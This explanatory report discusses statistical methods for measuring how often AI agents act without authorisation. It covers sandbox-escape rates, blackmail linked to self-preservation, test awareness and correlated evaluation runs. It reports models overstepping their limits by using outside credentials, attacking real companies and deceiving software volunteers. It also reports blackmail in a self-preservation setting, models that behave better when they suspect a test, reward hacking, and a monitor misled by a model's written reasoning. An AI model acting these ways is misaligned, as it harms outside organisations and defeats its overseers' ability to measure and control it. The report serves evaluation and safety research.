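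There is also fairly good evidence that, in the four models Macar and colleagues studied, explicit statements about survival have little further effect on whether the model blackmails once the preceding reasoning is in place. That counts against quoting such a statement from a transcript as the reason for the blackmail. Self-preservation may still have played a part, because it could have influenced the model through the earlier text or through activations that the text didn't express.

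None of this explains the published run of Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was not one of those four models. A researcher who wanted to explain it would need to resample its reasoning from several points, starting with the prompt, to find where blackmail became likely. Copying the same reasoning into a prompt without the threat would then show how much of the threat's effect persists through the reasoning alone. Lynch and colleagues take a similar approach to their own cases. They treat written reasoning with caution, and judge why a model acted partly by checking what alternatives it had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs.

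## Estimating how often AI agents act without authorisation

Researchers can explain one run well and still not know how often the behaviour occurs. A developer needs to estimate this before letting an AI agent work unsupervised on real computers. One way is to put the agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and count how often the agent uses something outside it.

Anthropic did this with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5. Between the two Mythos models,

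risk ratio = 0.39 / 0.031 ≈ 12.6

The precision of this ratio depends mainly on the smaller rate. With 100 independent scenarios per model, the ratio's 95% range would be roughly 4 to 41, and with 1,000 it would be 9 to 18. In either case, chance is unlikely to explain the fall. But chance could easily explain the gap between 3.3% and 3.1%, which would take about 120,000 scenarios per model to detect reliably.

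### What could have lowered the rate

A risk ratio of 12.6 corresponds to a fraction of attributable risk (FAR) of 0.92, but this comparison can't show what the 92% is attributable to, because Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 differ in many ways at once. Comparing them is more like comparing the weather of two decades than comparing climate simulations with and without human influence.

In an assessment of four earlier security incidents, Anthropic says it has no confirmed explanation for the differences between its models in similar tests. It suspects reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to earn rewards by exploiting flaws in its tasks. Anthropic has since removed or repaired many flawed tasks and added "alignment environments", including impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. Either change could have lowered the rate of unauthorised actions. Mythos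 5.2 might also be better at finding permitted solutions, or at recognising tests and behaving well in them. In the last case, its behaviour in real use might not have improved.

A rate can sometimes be split to show where a fall occurred. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action. Out of 150 runs, the rate was 82% for Mythos 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. In every harmful run, the model had treated at least part of the situation as fake. Shepherd's formula therefore applies, with that conclusion in place of the weather pattern:

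rate = P(model concludes it is fake) × P(severe harm given that conclusion)

Anthropic reports that both factors were lower in the newer models. For example, if Mythos 5.1 reached the conclusion two thirds as often as Mythos 5, and did harm 60% as often after reaching it, its overall rate would be 40% of the older model's, which matches the fall from 82% to 33%. But the split doesn't identify which change in training lowered the rate. It also doesn't show that the conclusion caused the harm, since Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5 was partly finding reasons to continue.

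### Five rates for one model

The rate also depends on the event class. The table shows five results for Mythos 5. The fourth comes from a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test in which agents had real internet access.

| Situation | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution | At least one severely harmful action | 82% |
| Coding tasks impossible within a simulated sandbox | An attempt to cross the boundary | 59% |
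| Deliberately weakened sandbox | Using outside credentials or files | 39% |
| AISI's hacking exercise | Unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations | 21% |
| Simplified copy of an attack by another company's agents | Attacking a simulated website | 0% |

None of these figures is the model's general rate of unauthorised action. Even the ranking of models depends on the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did severe harm in only 27% of the hacking exercises, but tried to cross the boundary in 70% of the coding tasks, more often than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross it in those tasks, but Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% comes from a different test, so these results don't show that Mythos 5.2 is worse.

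Anthropic expects its 82% figure to be higher than a fixed test would give, because another AI model ran the exercise and tried to draw out misbehaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often agents meet impossible tasks or unclear permissions in ordinary use.

The choice of denominator matters as much for real incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six runs, or one in 23,500, in which models had broken into real systems. After finding a seventh run elsewhere, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. In most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity for such an attack, so the second rate is a poor guide to how often models attack when they can.

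Misclassified runs can distort a low rate far more than a high one. Anthropic relies largely on other models to grade its tests. If a grader wrongly flagged 2% of harmless runs, a measured rate of 39% would mean a true rate of about 38%, but a measured rate of 3.1% would mean a true rate of about 1.1%. The ratio between the two true rates would be 34, instead of the measured 12.6. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates because a grader's errors partly cancel, but this applies only to the difference between two rates, not to their ratio.

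### Runs that influence one another

AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. One of the ten used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the other nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. If those 43 runs were independent, the 95% interval for that rate would be about 11% to 35%.

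The agents did not act independently. One left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts and other material it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity. The uncertainty is therefore larger than it would be if the agents had been independent, and counting actions instead of runs would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

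Runs can also be related without any contact between them. If a model misbehaves once in a scenario, it is likely to do so again in the same scenario. For n runs in total, with m runs of each scenario and a correlation ρ between outcomes within a scenario,

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In one evaluation, Anthropic ran 12 scenarios five times each, 60 runs in total. If ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario, is 0.5, these give only as much information as 20 independent runs. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they give only as much as 12. Adding scenarios usually improves the estimate more than repeating existing ones.

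### What no failures can rule out

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent runs without leaving its sandbox. The highest true rate compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.01. An agent that leaves its sandbox in 1% of runs would still pass all 300 about one time in 20. In a million similar tasks, it would leave about 10,000 times.

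The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. The limit is higher if the runs are correlated. If the 300 runs were 30 scenarios repeated ten times, with a correlation of 0.5 between repeats of the same scenario, they would be equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the true rate could be as high as 5%.

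The limit also applies only to situations like those in the test. Mythos 5.1 had a rate of zero in Anthropic's simulated sandbox, yet an outside partner saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity. The two results are consistent because the partner tested the model under different conditions.

### When the model suspects a test

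All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same in a test as elsewhere. That assumption is doubtful for Mythos 5.2. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Let s be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios, and b its rate in the others. Then

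measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose s was also 0.96 in the sandbox test that gave 3.1%. If suspicion makes no difference, b is 3.1% too. If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, b is 0.031/0.04, or 78%. Both are extreme cases, and the 96% comes from a different test. A model may also consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. But when a model nearly always suspects a test, we can learn very little about b from the measured rate alone.

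To learn more, researchers have to vary how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2 with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

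If suspicion reduced sandbox violations by the same factor, b would be about 13%, four times the measured rate. This is only an illustration, because peralice tested one environment over a couple of days and called the results very tentative. But the experiment shows that a model's rate can fall when the model is told about a test. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than Opus 5.5 in a set of deliberate traps, but outside them it seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. A similar difference between traps and other settings could account for some of the fall in sandbox violations.

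cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's measurements of how often its models' suspicion of being tested affects what they do in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Evidence from inside the network linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed the models' behaviour, or even in which direction.

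An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can raise or lower its rate of misbehaviour. It may behave better if it concludes that somebody is checking its conduct, but it may take more risks if it concludes that nothing around it is real. In the harmful runs of Anthropic's hacking exercise, the model had concluded that nothing around it was real, so the exercise may overestimate how often the same model would do harm in a setting it recognised as real.

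### Anecdotes and missing controls

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticises research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend, and compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Washoe may have invented a name for the swan, or named the water and then the bird. Later, video of another chimpanzee, Nim, showed that many of his signs copied ones his teachers had just made.

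Summerfield and colleagues criticised work on scheming for similar faults: too much weight on anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory, and descriptions that assume human-like intentions. Controls matter because a model that deceives someone after being told to succeed at any cost may be following that instruction. To check, researchers have to remove the instruction, or the supposed motive, and see whether the deception stops.

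A single incident can also make a model look safer than it is. In one case from Anthropic's assessment, an internal research model attacked a real company's systems, then identified them as real and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of continuations. Someone who read only the original transcript could therefore overestimate how reliably the model stops.

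Some later research has better controls, and the blackmail test already included prompts with neither a threat nor a goal conflict, which produced no blackmail. The criticism is also weaker against a claim that something can happen, because one well-documented case is enough to show that. AISI, where Summerfield and several co-authors worked, described the behaviour in its own incident as "possible, sustained, and new", but added that it could not say how likely such behaviour was in other settings.

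Researchers also learn from single cases which situations to test. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Repeating its existing tests any number of times would not have revealed the problem. It now includes such exercises in its standard testing.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

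Explaining why a particular run went wrong requires evidence about that run, which failure counts from other runs don't provide. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the systems of a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. Anthropic resampled the run from the moment the model found the company, and the model went on to act against the company's system in 69% of continuations. The rate was 67% when Anthropic added evidence that the company was real, but 23% when it added a notice that access was not permitted. The model's assumption that it had permission therefore mattered more than any doubt about whether the company was real.

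If investigators miss a fault in the model, most of the harm falls on the next organisation it attacks. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement because it had relied too much on what the models wrote. A monitoring system also relied too much on what Mythos 5 wrote, flagging about 1% of its actions when the system could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. A false alarm mainly harms the developer, who may retrain a model to remove a fault it doesn't have, and also harms users if the new version refuses legitimate work.

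To find out whether a change in training raises the rate of misbehaviour, researchers need to compare models that differ only in that change, over many runs. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 3% to 6%, they need about 750 independent runs of each model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early alignment environments and one without. The second version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so comparing the two could not isolate the effect of the environments. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment, but within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found it more usable, and Anthropic released it.

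Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the alignment environments was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned. It left them out partly because it gave too much weight to weak evidence that they made the model lazy, which it no longer believes. It also gave too little weight to the harm of removing them, and organisations outside Anthropic were exposed to that harm.

In a later experiment that gives better evidence, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more alignment environments. It then scored how far each version twisted evidence to justify its actions, from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The new version averaged about 2.8, and Mythos 5 as released averaged about 4.1. Both started from the same point, so the extra training is a plausible cause of the difference. But Anthropic did only one training run of each kind, and more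 tests of the two finished models cannot show how much the result would vary if it repeated the training.

Showing that a model has a general disposition, such as recklessness, requires both rates across varied situations, which show how widely the behaviour occurs, and experiments on individual runs, which show whether it has the same cause each time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, and the evidence suggests that Mythos 5's is context-dependent. The model crossed boundaries in both hacking and ordinary coding tasks, but the rate ranged from 0% to 82%, and Anthropic found no sign in the incidents that it was pursuing goals beyond its task.

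The experiments suggest that the cases share a tendency to carry on with a course of action. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers added a reminder of the permitted scope immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The same pattern appeared in the incidents with Opus 4.7 and the internal model, so the tendency is not unique to Mythos 5. Researchers would still need to test for it in tasks where nothing is forbidden or impossible before calling it general.

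Missing a dangerous disposition could harm many people who never chose to use the model. In AISI's test, an agent tried to deceive volunteers who maintain public software, and a human reviewer stopped it. A false alarm could delay a useful model or keep it off the market, which would hurt its developer and customers. The developer usually decides how much evidence is enough, but much of the harm from a missed disposition falls on outsiders, which is a good reason for independent investigators to see the evidence too. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent group, access to its transcripts and staff to investigate the four incidents.
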